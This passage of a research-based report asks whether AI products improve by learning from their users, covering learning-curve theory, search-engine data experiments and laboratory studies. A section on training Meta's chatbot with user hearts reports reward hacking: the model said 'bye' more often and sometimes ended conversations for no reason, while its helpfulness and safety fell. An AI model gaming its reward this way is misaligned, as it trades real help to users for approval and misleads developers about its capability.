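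Growth in use for reasons other than quality could matter more. If use doubled every year because the price fell or the developer opened new offices, data would soon double every year too, and quality would rise by about 7% a year without slowing, doubling in ten years. A forecaster who sees a product improve while its user base grows quickly might attribute the improvement to the loop when a price cut caused it.

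The assistant's starting stock is everything it learned from its static corpus. If deployment experience adds a tenth to that stock, quality rises by slightly less than 1%. This assumes that a correction to a bakery's ledger is worth no more than the same amount of web text, which is probably too pessimistic. A bookkeeping assistant may need a separate learning curve for bookkeeping, with a small starting stock and a larger value of a.

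### Diminishing returns from a long tail

One explanation for a being below 1 is that most work repeats. Zipf's law, which linguists found in word counts, describes how quickly frequencies fall from common items to rare ones. In a general version of the law, the frequency of the jth most common item is proportional to 1/j^s, where s is the Zipf exponent. If s is 2 for the assistant's jobs, the most common type, perhaps paying an electricity bill, makes up 61% of all jobs, the second 15% and the third 7%. A rare type, such as claiming insurance for an oven lost in a fire, might rank around 400th.

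Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed the simplest possible learner for data like this. It remembers every type it has met and fails only on types it has not met. Under Zipf's law with exponent 2, the chance that a job is of type j is

p(j) = 6/(π²j²)

The chance that type j is still missing after n independent jobs is (1 − p(j))^n. Adding up over all types gives two totals:

Distinct types met = Σ [1 − (1 − p(j))^n]

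Share of new jobs of an unseen type = Σ p(j)(1 − p(j))^n

A type will probably have turned up once its expected count, n × p(j), reaches about 1. For 1,000 jobs that covers the 24 commonest types, and a scattering of rarer ones adds some 20 more. The general formulas of Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, give approximate values for large n:

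Distinct types met ≈ 1.38 √n

Unseen share ≈ 0.69/√n

About 44 distinct types therefore appear in 1,000 jobs, and about 1,380 appear in a million. The share of new jobs that belong to an unseen type falls from about 2.2% after 1,000 jobs to 0.07% after a million. The second thousand jobs add only about 18 types to the first 44.

For other values of s, the number of distinct types grows as n^(1/s) and the unseen share falls as n^(−(1−1/s)). *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law* (Boytsov, 2017) proved the first result, and Hutter showed the second.

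### Patel's power-law conjecture

The long tail is a reason to expect returns to follow a power law in the number of deployed instances, as Patel conjectures. If every instance does the same number of jobs from the same mix, total jobs are proportional to the number of instances. If s is 2, a thousand times as many instances would encounter about 32 times as many types of job, and the share of work still unseen would be about 1/32 as large.

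The tail has to go on indefinitely for this to work. If bookkeeping consisted of 100 equally common types of job, the unseen share would fall exponentially, to below 0.005% after 1,000 jobs. Hutter found a mixture of the two patterns in the first 20,469 words of a book. The power law fitted fairly well at moderate sizes, but the error eventually fell faster because the sample contained a limited number of different words.

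Under a power law, whether Patel's millionth consultant would still learn something important depends on s. With s at 2 and one job per consultant, the millionth has about one chance in 1,450 of meeting a new type. With s at 1.1, the formulas of Gnedin and colleagues give an unseen share of about 60% after 1,000 jobs and 32% after a million, so the millionth consultant's chance is almost one in three. Routine bookkeeping may be closer to the first case and scientific research to the second, but that is a guess, and how much a new type matters is a separate question.

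*Agent-World* (2026) provides a rough experimental parallel, using simulated training environments instead of deployed instances. As the number of environments rose from zero to almost 2,000, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains were large up to 500 environments and smaller after that. These six data points are compatible with Patel's conjecture, but also with logarithmic growth or a ceiling.

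Counting types also leaves out the benefit of practice. Hutter's learner needs one example of each type, whereas a language model may need many. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that when data for mathematical training was scarce, the total volume of training mattered more than the number of different examples, and moderate repetition worked well. So the assistant may still learn something from the hundredth electricity bill. But a developer could get some of the same benefit without more customers by training on the first bill again.

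### Published learning curves

Researchers have measured learning curves for language models mostly in pretraining, where the error is loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. The avoidable loss tends to fall as D^(−a), so if quality means one divided by the avoidable loss, the published exponents are values of a.

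They vary widely. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) cites 0.095 from early work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues and contrasts it with 0.2, the value implied by how quickly new information appears in long texts. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) cites two estimates from Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, and argues that the true value is one third. The table adds Hutter's learner and shows how large b would have to be in each case.

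| Source of the exponent | a | Fall in error when data doubles | Quality accelerates if b exceeds | Data reaches infinity if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, cited by Dębowski | 0.095 | 6% | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| New information in long texts, from Dębowski | 0.20 | 13% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Chinchilla, original estimate | 0.28 | 18% | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Theory of Liu and Gore | 0.33 | 21% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
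| Chinchilla, later replication | 0.37 | 23% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Hutter's learner, Zipf exponent 2 | 0.50 | 29% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

When b is 2, one of the two Chinchilla estimates of a implies that quality growth slows and the other implies that it accelerates, although both come from the same experiments. A forecast of this kind therefore can't be much more accurate than its estimate of a.

There is also a dispute about where the exponents come from. Hutter and Dębowski attribute them to the tail of the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) take a related approach in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predicted exponents from two statistical properties of text, without fitting anything to the learning curves, and matched the results of training on two text collections. Liu and Gore think the exponent comes mainly from the way language models turn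 their calculations into probabilities, so a different tail would change the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent. If they are right, we could infer little about a from the long tail of bookkeeping, though they call this a hypothesis that needs more verification. Neither side tested its theory on deployment records, so the pretraining exponents are at best a rough guide here.

### The scale of quality is arbitrary

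One divided by error is only one way to measure quality, and accountants don't use it to choose software. Measuring quality on a different scale would change some of the results above but not others.

In the worked case, a is 0.1 and b is 2. If a second analyst defines quality as the tenth power of the old measure, a becomes 1 and b becomes 0.2. The product ab is still 0.2, and the data and the number of users grow exactly as before. But a(1 + b) rises from 0.3 to 1.2, so quality now accelerates, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Whether quality accelerates therefore depends on the scale chosen for quality, which has no effect on whether data growth is polynomial, exponential or explosive.

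For Hutter's learner, two reasonable measures of quality give very different values of a. Increasing the number of jobs from 1,000 to a million cuts the unseen share by a factor of about 32, so a is 0.5 if quality is measured by that reduction. If quality is instead the share of jobs that the learner can handle, it rises from 97.8% to 99.93%, a gain of about 2%, and a is roughly 0.003 over this range.

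This also means that a and b have to refer to the same scale, so nobody can take a from a table of pretraining results and b from a customer survey. It would be safer to estimate their product directly, by measuring how much use rises when a developer trains on more data and changes nothing else. Experiments on search engines have come closer to measuring the effect of data on quality than the full effect of data on use.

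### Rare errors and the value of the last few per cent

The gain from 97.8% to 99.93% makes a large difference when a task has many parts. Suppose the bakery's quarterly accounts have 100 entries, drawn independently from the same mix of jobs. After the assistant has learned from 1,000 jobs, about 11% of such accounts contain no entry of an unseen type, so a human has to go through nearly every set. After a million jobs, about 93% contain none, so the assistant could finish most sets alone.

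Tucker and colleagues make the same point with a success rate that rises from 0.99 to 0.999, which increases the expected number of tasks before the first error from 99 to 999. They also note that some products, such as self-driving cars, have little value below a reliability threshold. If a car needs a driver on one trip in a hundred, someone still has to be available to drive it.

A single value of b cannot describe demand like this. Use might hardly respond while the assistant improves from poor to mediocre, jump when firms no longer have to check every entry, and level off once they have handed over all their bookkeeping. Near the threshold, ab could exceed 1 for a time even if a is small, causing a burst of growth followed by the slow phase in the bottom row of the first table. A forecast that treated b as constant would miss the burst if b was measured before the threshold, and would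 predict an explosion if b was measured during the burst.

### Harder work brings new kinds of data

The tail calculation also assumes that the mix of jobs stays fixed. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) points out that the usual derivation requires random draws from an endless list that exists in advance. If better models attract harder work, as Patel argued in August, the list changes as the model improves.

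Part of this is easy to add to the loop. If better models also get more useful feedback from each session, so that k rises as Q^c, then c adds to b. But with a at 0.1, b + c would still have to reach 10 before growth became exponential.

New kinds of work could make a bigger difference. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) and *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) use an urn of coloured balls to model how one novelty leads to others. Each colour could stand for a type of job. After every draw, the ball goes back with ρ more of the same colour, because familiar work tends to recur. When a colour is drawn for the first time, ν + 1 balls of entirely new colours are added as well. If ν is smaller than ρ, the number of distinct colours drawn grows as the number of draws to the power ν/ρ, so returns diminish as before. If ν is larger than ρ, the number of distinct colours grows in proportion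 to the number of draws, and the share of draws that produce a new colour settles at (ν−ρ)/(ν+1). With ν at 5 and ρ at 4, that share is one in six.

In that world the assistant would keep learning new types of work at a constant rate per job. Its users might not notice, because a firm that first handed over its electricity bills, then its payroll and then the purchase of a competitor would keep running into unfamiliar problems at the same rate. A developer would see a great deal of progress if it counted the types of work the assistant could do, but none if it tracked complaints. This scenario is the best case for Patel's August forecast. Whether ν is larger than ρ in any real occupation has to be measured, and the answer probably differs between bookkeeping, where tax law limits the possibilities, and research.

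### Ceilings

Even with a fixed mix of work, a may not be constant. In *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at ByteDance gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, with regular feedback. The agents learned within a single run, which is different from pooling users' data, but the shape of the curve is informative. The average score S followed

S = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is a ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it and β sets the steepness. On this curve the exponent that corresponds to a is β(1 − S/S_max). It is close to β at the beginning, half of β when the score is halfway to the ceiling, and a tenth of β at 90%. If learning from users followed the same curve, ab would fall towards zero whatever the value of b, and no explosion could last.

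Early results may not reveal a ceiling. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a power law fitted to runs of 1,500 to 50,000 chip-hours predicted an eventual score of 1.0, but the actual curve levelled off near 0.65. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared an S-shaped curve with a straight line, both plotted against the logarithm of computation, and found them often almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. With further training, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, and one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

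Some of these ceilings come from the test, since no score can exceed 100%. The slow start of an S-shaped curve can also mislead, by making forecasts too low. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) derives such a curve for data built from nested rules. Examples help very little until there are enough to reveal the lowest level of rules, which then makes the higher levels easier to find. A developer might therefore collect ledgers for a year with no visible benefit and give up shortly before they became useful.

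### Copies that learn the same thing

The third equation counts every unit of use equally, but a thousand copies of one model, working for a thousand similar bakeries, may supply much less than a thousand times the information. They meet the same suppliers' invoices and, because they share weights, tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth when the aim is to estimate an average:

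n_effective = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two observations. If r is 0.01, a thousand copies count as about 91 independent ones, and a million count as about 100.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar collapse in teams of AI agents that discussed their answers. At every team size, agents corrected more answers than they spoiled. But their answers also became more alike, so the team's effective size was far smaller than the number of agents. Copies working at separate firms don't usually confer, so the effect on them could be weaker.

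The formula applies to questions that many copies share, such as whether accountants usually book oven repairs as a running cost. It puts no such limit on copies in different trades discovering new types of work. The loop's k therefore depends on who the users are. Once the assistant has learned from several hundred bakeries, its first few florists might teach it more than another thousand bakeries would.

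## Search engine experiments on the value of more users' data

Web search is the best-measured case of a product that learns from use. The search engine logs how often people click each link after each query. If most people who type a query skip the top link and click the third, the engine can move the third link up for the next person. Each click arrives within seconds of the results and costs almost nothing to store. The accounting assistant would have data this clear only if an accountant marked every entry right or wrong as soon as it appeared.

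Much of the research comes from competition policy. Google handles about 90% of searches in many countries, and economists disagree about whether it has a better algorithm or just more clicks to learn from. If the clicks matter most, a rival with few users can't catch up by hiring better engineers. The same would be true of AI developers if their models learned mainly from deployment.

Ordinary search records aren't enough to determine whether more user data improves results, because queries that many people type, such as "facebook.com", are also easy to answer. An engine would therefore appear to do better on queries where it has more data, even if the data didn't help. A fair test has to vary how much data the same engine has for the same queries.

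### The Cliqz experiment

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, reported a test of this kind. They ran it in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, a few days before it closed down. They describe a list of search results r as

r = f(q, I, D; θ(D))

where q is the query, I is the engine's index of web pages, D is its record of past clicks and θ stands for the settings of its algorithm. Clicks can improve results directly, when the engine looks up what people chose before, and indirectly, when engineers retrain the algorithm on them. The experiment changed D and kept everything else the same, including θ, so it measured only the direct effect.

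Cliqz sorted one week of German users' queries into five groups by frequency, and the researchers drew 1,000 from each. Cliqz then answered each sampled query at 12 levels of data, from 100% of its click records down to 0.1%. To reduce the data, it multiplied each click count by the chosen fraction and rounded down. A link with ten clicks kept five at the 50% level, one at 10% and none at 1%. The algorithm could still use clicks from similar queries, so clicks after "Lady Gaga best songs" helped to answer "Lady Gaga best hits".

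Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated the results for 493 of the queries at five of the levels, along with results from Google and from Microsoft's Bing for the same queries. They scored each list from 1 to 7 without knowing which engine had produced it, and about four people saw each list. If an engine returned nothing, the researchers entered a 1. The researchers could not use clicks to measure quality because no real user saw the cut-down results.

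The table combines the paper's traffic figures with ratings from its supplement, also titled *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (2025). The gains are regression estimates that adjust for differences in rater strictness and query difficulty.

| Group | Share of distinct queries | Searches per query per week | Share of traffic | Rating gained from 10% to 100% of data | Rating gained from 50% to 100% | Google's lead over Cliqz |
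|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Popular | 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Less popular | 4% | 3.2 | 10% | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Rare | 20% | 1.2 | 18% | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Rarest | 75% | 1.0 | 56% | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

Klein and colleagues conclude that about 20% of Cliqz's data was enough for the three more popular groups of queries. That figure is slightly too low for one of the three, the less popular group, which gained another 0.33 points between 20% and 100% of the data, almost as much as the rare group's 0.35. Its curve flattens nearer to half the data. For the rare group, the last doubling of the data still added 0.31 points, and the curve was not levelling off.

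Rare and rarest queries together make up 74% of the traffic. When ratings are weighted by traffic, the last doubling of data improved Cliqz's results by about 0.2 points, nearly all of it on these two groups. The two groups also account for more than 90% of Google's weighted lead. On queries made at least a few times a week, Cliqz, which was about to close, was almost as good as Google.

Cliqz might not have closed the gap even with Google's data. Google also had a different index and algorithm, which may be particularly good at unusual queries, and Klein and colleagues leave open whether Cliqz could ever have caught up. Google led by one point on the rarest queries, so Cliqz would have needed several more doublings of its data, each probably improving its results less than the one before. Google's lead was only 0.49 points on the easier of these rare queries, those for which Cliqz found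 something even with 1% of its data.

The researchers consider their estimates conservative because a real engine with less data would also have noisier counts and a worse-trained algorithm, which the experiment left out. But rounding click counts down may have overstated the benefit of more data for rare queries. In a small worked example in the supplement, seven query-link pairs have 15 clicks in total, but "half the data" leaves only four because every link with a single click drops to zero. If Cliqz's real logs contained many links with one click, going from 50% to 100% of the data much more than doubled the clicks for the rarest queries, and the 0.31 points overstate what a true doubling would add.

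### Whether better results bring more use

The data flywheel depends on better results attracting more searches. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this link with a field experiment in the United States. In spring 2024, 2,354 desktop users installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. Two months later, 1,461 of them met all the conditions for the final analysis, and about 96% of those used Google.

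The researchers asked one randomly chosen group to pick a search engine and walked them through the settings. Only 1.2% of the Google users in it picked Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users switched. When the payments ended and they had to choose again, a third of those who had switched stayed with Bing. In a later survey, 66% of those who chose to stay said Bing was better than they had expected. The researchers offered a further group $10 to switch to Bing for two days. Among those who accepted, Bing's share was still 46% after two months, although many had forgotten to switch back or thought it was too much effort.

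So people's choice of search engine depended heavily on habit and on what they had tried. The extension also made the results worse for some of the people paid to use Bing, by reversing the order of the links on every page. The share of searches in which the user clicked the top link fell from about 24% to 8%, and people rated Bing lower. Yet Bing's share of their later searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, which is compatible with no effect or with a loss of up to nine points.

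### How much Google's data would help Bing

A separate part of the study used Microsoft's logs to estimate how data improves results. The researchers sampled 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of in the previous year and followed each through the next one. They measured quality by the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicked the top result. This rate tended to decline as a query aged, whatever Bing showed. For example, people who search for a news event early may want to read about it, while later searchers may only want to check the date. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that came from a change in the top result.

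They fitted the click-through rate after n searches to the curve

click-through rate = α + β(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

and estimated β at 0.0056 and θ at 0.95. If θ were exactly 1, the curve would be logarithmic and each doubling of searches would add the same amount. At 0.95 it is very close to that, and each doubling adds roughly half a percentage point. Two earlier studies of search logs found gains of similar size. Between 300 and 1,900 searches, He and colleagues (2017) measured an improvement of about two points, against 1.5 on this curve. Schaefer and Sapi (2023), using data from Yahoo, found three to five points between the first search and the 5,000th, against 6.1.

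On this estimate, access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. When Allcott and colleagues put that improvement into a model of how people choose search engines, Google's share of the US desktop market stayed at 88.9%. Even in an imaginary market where everyone knew how good both engines were and could switch without effort, sharing the data moved Google's share by only about 0.1 percentage points. The model also contains the full loop, in which a larger share brings more data and better results, but including it made the other simulated policies only about 1% more effective at changing market shares.

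These figures also give a rough value for ab, the product that has to exceed 1 for growth to run away. Bing has about a ninth of the combined searches of the two engines, so a, measured on the click-through scale, is about

ln(24.8/23.5) ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.025

Reversing the results cut clicks on the top link by about 65%. Bing's later share among these users was roughly a third before the change and fell by about a tenth of that level. This makes b about 0.1, or 0.3 if the true loss was nine percentage points, and ab is below 0.01 in both cases. The estimate comes from users' behaviour over a few weeks after they were given worse results. A lasting improvement that reviewers wrote about might attract more people, but b would have to be about 40 for the loop to run away.

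Allcott and colleagues call the data analysis more speculative than their experiment. The curve comes entirely from new queries, few of which became popular, so applying it to Google's volume requires extrapolation. When they reran the market model with the strongest response to quality that their experiment allowed, data sharing had a larger effect, but still small compared with getting people to try Bing.

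### A product that rebuilt its own data

The work on Cliqz and Bing compared different amounts of data without changing what a company collected. Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, observed a company as it built up its own data. They worked with a Chinese technology company whose app suggested ways to complete a search as the user typed. The company had only recently entered the search market and had too few good suggestions, so it paid the country's leading search engine for more and ranked them together with its own.

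For 108 days in 2021, the company withheld the leader's suggestions from a random half of 2.39 million users. Both halves had the same ranking algorithm and screen, and the company updated each half's system only with data from that half. Users without the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. The estimated drop was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks and around 4% in the last few. An experiment of only a few weeks would have overestimated the value of the leader's suggestions by about a factor of two.

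Lei and colleagues think the company's own data made up the difference, because users' clicks on its own suggestions now showed which ones were good. To check whether people had merely got used to worse suggestions, they looked at people using the search bar for the first time, and the loss shrank among them too. More direct evidence comes from detailed records of about 23,500 users. If a user had searched for the same thing before, about 85% of the loss disappeared. Searches by other people also helped, but each tenfold increase in them offset only about a fifth of the loss.

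That is a rare measurement of within-user and across-user learning in the same product, and the within-user effect looks much stronger. Some of that effect may be simple memory, because the ranking algorithm already used each user's search history. The two kinds of learning can also reinforce each other. Schaefer and Sapi found that Yahoo learned faster from additional searches when it had information about the individual users. Older personal data may be less useful. According to Lei and colleagues, Chiou and Tucker (2017) found no change in click-through rates after companies including Yahoo and Microsoft cut the time they kept such data to 90 days.

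Quality again had very little effect on how much people searched. People with the worse suggestions ran as many searches as everyone else, but pressed the search button 5.7% more often instead of choosing a suggestion. A 10% fall in clicks on suggestions led to only a 1.85% fall in clicks on the top search result. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the leader's data from the effect of its skill in using that data, because the company bought finished suggestions and never saw the clicks used to produce them.

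### Why the studies seem to disagree

At Cliqz, extra data helped most with rare queries, but in the Chinese experiment the loss came from popular categories. A category covers a whole subject, though, so a popular one can include thousands of queries that hardly anyone types. The leader's suggestions also reflected what large numbers of people were searching for at the time, so they would have been most useful on popular subjects. Whether a query is rare also depends on how much data a company has, so a newcomer can be short of data even on common queries. With only 1% of its clicks, Cliqz returned nothing for half of the rated queries, and its rating for the less popular group fell by about three points.

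The two larger studies also appear to disagree about market power. Klein and colleagues argue that mandatory data sharing is necessary for more competition, though probably not sufficient, while in Allcott and colleagues' model data sharing changes almost nothing. One reason is that they studied companies of very different sizes. On the rarest queries, raters gave Cliqz 4.70, Bing 5.46 and Google 5.70. Bing already has so much data that adding Google's clicks would improve its results only a little. More data would have helped Cliqz much more, but the model includes only Google and Bing, so it can't be used to estimate the effect on a company like Cliqz.

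The studies also measured different parts of the feedback loop. Klein and colleagues measured search quality but not its effect on usage. They noted that average ratings put the three engines in the same order as their market shares, and thought it conceivable that moderate differences in quality led to drastic differences in share. Searching is free, so people have little reason to use the second-best engine. The field experiment makes this explanation less likely, at least for Google and Bing. Many people were content with Bing once they had tried it, and those who got its results in reverse order did not leave in large numbers.

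### What carries over to language models

If the accounting assistant's work has a long tail like Cliqz's, it will soon handle electricity bills as well as a rival with ten times as many customers, and extra customers will help mainly with rare cases such as the oven lost in a fire. Bing's position suggests that a developer with a ninth of the leader's deployment experience might be only slightly behind, which fits Patel's December 2025 view better than the August 2026 one. The Chinese experiment suggests that even a new product can make up a good part of a data disadvantage within months if it already has plenty of users.

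The finding that use responds only weakly to quality is less likely to carry over to AI products. A poor search result wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but an accountant who corrects the same mistake every week has a reason to look for another product, and a firm may hand over much more work once it can stop checking every entry. The search experiments could not detect this kind of growth, because Cliqz answered a fixed set of queries and nobody in the field experiment could give Bing a larger job because it had improved.

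Agents' tasks are also much longer than searches. A search engine makes one decision, the order of the links, and the user's click usually shows which link was useful. If an agent keeps a bakery's accounts, a query from the tax office may not reveal which of a hundred entries was wrong. The log of an agent's job holds more information than a click, but it takes more work to learn from, and developers may draw the wrong lesson.

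Even clicks can be a misleading measure of search quality. When Allcott and colleagues reversed Bing's results, clicks on advertisements roughly doubled, from about 1.7% of searches to 3.6%, presumably because the ads were now more useful than the links around them. An engine that counted every click as a success would have recorded part of this damage as an improvement. The researchers knew the results were worse because they had reversed them, but a developer that sees accountants approve more of the assistant's drafts can't be sure that the drafts have improved.

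Search engines and language models may differ most in how widely they can apply what they learn from one record. The Cliqz experiment varied something close to a table that lists the links people chose for each query. A new click improves the entry for that query and perhaps the entries for similar ones. Training a language model on corrections would instead work through θ(D), the indirect route in Klein and colleagues' equation, which they deliberately held fixed. If the model learned from corrections how repairs differ from purchases, it could apply that knowledge to a machine no customer had ever owned. Each record would then be worth more than a click, and the gains at Cliqz would understate how much deployment experience can improve a model. Allcott and colleagues allowed for learning across queries in one version of their analysis and got similar results, but a search engine has much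 less scope for such transfer than a language model.

The same ability could also make users' data less valuable. In a draft of their paper, Klein and colleagues (2023) suggested treating language models as a drastic improvement in the algorithm for a given amount of data, though they thought user data could remain essential for new entrants. Cliqz needed clicks on rare queries because it had little other information. A language model trained on the tax code and thousands of insurance policies might handle the burnt oven correctly before any customer has corrected it.

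## Laboratory experiments in which language models learn from use

Researchers have begun to measure how much language models improve when they are trained on data from their own use, which the Cliqz experiment did not test. Forecasters need to know whether performance rises with the amount of experience, whether the gains extend to other users or tasks, and whether the model keeps its earlier abilities. No experiment so far provides good evidence on all three.

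### Learning from logs without scores

Online Experiential Learning, which Dong and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in March 2026, addresses the problem that most logs contain words but no reward. Each round has five steps:

1. The released model works on the user's side, and the software records its actions and the messages it gets back.
2. On the developer's server, the same model reads some of these records one at a time and adds general lessons to a growing list. It does this ten times with different random choices, which gives ten lists.
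3. The developer cuts a second batch of records into unfinished episodes, each of which stops just before the model had to act.
4. Two copies of the model face each unfinished episode. The teacher copy has a list of lessons in its context window and the student copy does not. The student writes a reply, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.
5. The developer releases the student and collects new records.

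Step 4 minimises the following quantity, averaged over the tokens of the student's reply:

KL(student's probabilities given the episode ‖ teacher's probabilities given the lessons and the episode)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. For the accounting assistant, a lesson might be that payments to a firm that services existing machines are usually running costs. After training, the model would apply this lesson without having to read it. Because the student writes only one reply per episode, the developer never needs access to the bakery's systems.

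The researchers tried the method on two small games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. The models were not told the rules and had to infer them from messages, such as a notice that a move had hit a wall. On Sokoban, a model with 4 billion weights at first solved 7.5% of maps it had not seen. It solved 10.9% with raw logs in its context window and 18.2% with lessons there instead. Training the lessons into the weights raised the score to 21.4%, while training on the raw logs gave only 7.8%, so nearly all the benefit of training depended on turning the logs into lessons first.

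Success rates rose again in later rounds. Within a round, extra records soon stopped helping. The lessons filled the context window, and on Frozen Lake the gains from training levelled off after about 1,280 games. The next round began with a better player, which produced more useful records. This suggests that frequent updates may matter more than many records per update, although the researchers did not compare the two directly.

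The source of the records also mattered. A model with 1.7 billion weights improved from 7.3% to 31.1% on Frozen Lake with lessons from its own games, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games. Researchers call the first kind on-policy data because it comes from the same version of the model that trains on it. If products behave the same way, a developer's old logs lose some of their value whenever it releases a new model. The simple model of the usage loop does not include this loss, so its data accumulates forever.

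The small model's score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, stayed close to its starting level when the model corrected its own replies, but declined when it imitated replies written by the teacher. The stable score is an encouraging sign that the model did not forget earlier skills, but it comes from only one test. The messages in the games were also much clearer than those in most workplaces, no real users took part, and the researchers did not check whether lessons from one game helped in the other.

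### Learning from what users keep

A user's correction is more informative than a message from a game because it contains the right answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team at Tencent, used such corrections to train a code completion model, which suggests code at the programmer's cursor.

Their software records the text on either side of the cursor and waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes that text. It then treats the code between the two sides as the correct answer, whether the programmer accepted the model's suggestion, edited it or ignored it. This code is often much longer than a useful suggestion, so another language model cuts it down to what the programmer needed at that moment. A further check removes faulty code, passwords and cases where it is unclear whether the model should have suggested anything. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes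 the model more likely to produce the final code when given the surrounding text.

Over five months, programmers at Tencent's cloud business went from accepting 25.7% of suggestions to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 25.0% without this training and 37.6% with it, and the trained model's rate was higher in every programming language the team listed. This is good evidence of across-user learning, since the outside programmers benefited from records they had not supplied.

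The Tencent team kept its main training set at 50,000 examples and spent the five months improving how it extracted, filtered and mixed them, so the rise in acceptance is not a learning curve. Some of the gain may come from the filtering rather than from the users. Acceptance can also rise because a model makes no suggestion when it is unsure. In relative terms, acceptance inside the company rose by 39%, but the share of code that the AI wrote rose by only 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The later versions presumably made fewer or shorter suggestions, which programmers may well prefer, but which is not the same as writing better code.

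In a separate test, the team did vary the amount of data, from 30,000 to 200,000 Python examples. The model's BLEU score, which measures how closely its output overlaps with a reference text, rose with some irregular points and no visible plateau. The team did not repeat the test with live users. The paper describes users' corrections as an "inexhaustible data engine", but a sevenfold range of data is limited evidence for that claim. The team also did not use standard coding tests, which it considers a poor guide to real work, so its results don't show whether the model lost any other abilities.

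### Learning from what users like

Most conversations with a chatbot leave no finished product to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used the heart symbol that users of Meta's AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They trained a reward model, a network that scores replies, to predict which ones would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with live results.

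They then used the predictions to train a model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the best score. The score measured helpfulness for some prompts, safety for others and predicted hearts for the rest. The researchers trained three versions, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and tested each on at least a million prompts from live users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

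Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, and safety scores fell too. The clearest change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. In a plain case of reward hacking, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version, which sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason.

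So the training worked, but it mainly made the model more likeable. Likeability could still drive a data flywheel. People who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the following week. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a developer might attract more use, and so more data, while its model became less helpful. The equations for the usage loop assumed that use rises with quality, and a forecaster who saw use and user ratings both rising could easily mistake the rise for growing capability.

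### When a written note is enough

Training on use is expensive, so it matters which improvements need it at all. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, mostly on a single model with 8 billion weights. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, only rewrite the instructions or notes that the model reads. Four change all the weights, and the other two compress experience into small additions or temporary changes. The results depended on what kind of change the model faced:

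- **New subjects.** The model learned tool use, financial questions and biology in that order, from 500 examples each. GEPA gained almost 40% on the financial questions and lost nearly all of it during the biology stage. Self-distillation, in which each new version also learns to stay close to the previous one, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three.
- **Changed facts.** The researchers used monthly copies of Wikipedia to test whether the model learned new facts and kept those that had not changed. GEPA learned the most new facts but damaged some old ones. Self-distillation did worse, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning picked up some new facts and did little harm.
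- **Weak signals.** The model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Reinforcement learning and written instructions both made predictions for later years worse, because they picked up noise. Self-distillation raised accuracy on later years from about 50% to 62%.
- **Linked tasks in one program.** In a copy of Gmail, an agent had to create a label, rename it and then apply it to a message. Written notes raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32% to 47%. Fine-tuning took the smaller model from zero to 40%, but on examples from a stronger agent, so this was not learning from its own use.

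Notes therefore seem to suit facts and procedures that stay within one job, while skills that build up across subjects, or from many weak hints, seem to need changes to the model's weights. The notes did poorly on new subjects partly because a single set of instructions had to serve every subject in turn. An accounting assistant could keep separate files for the bakery and a builder, so that neither overwrote the other.

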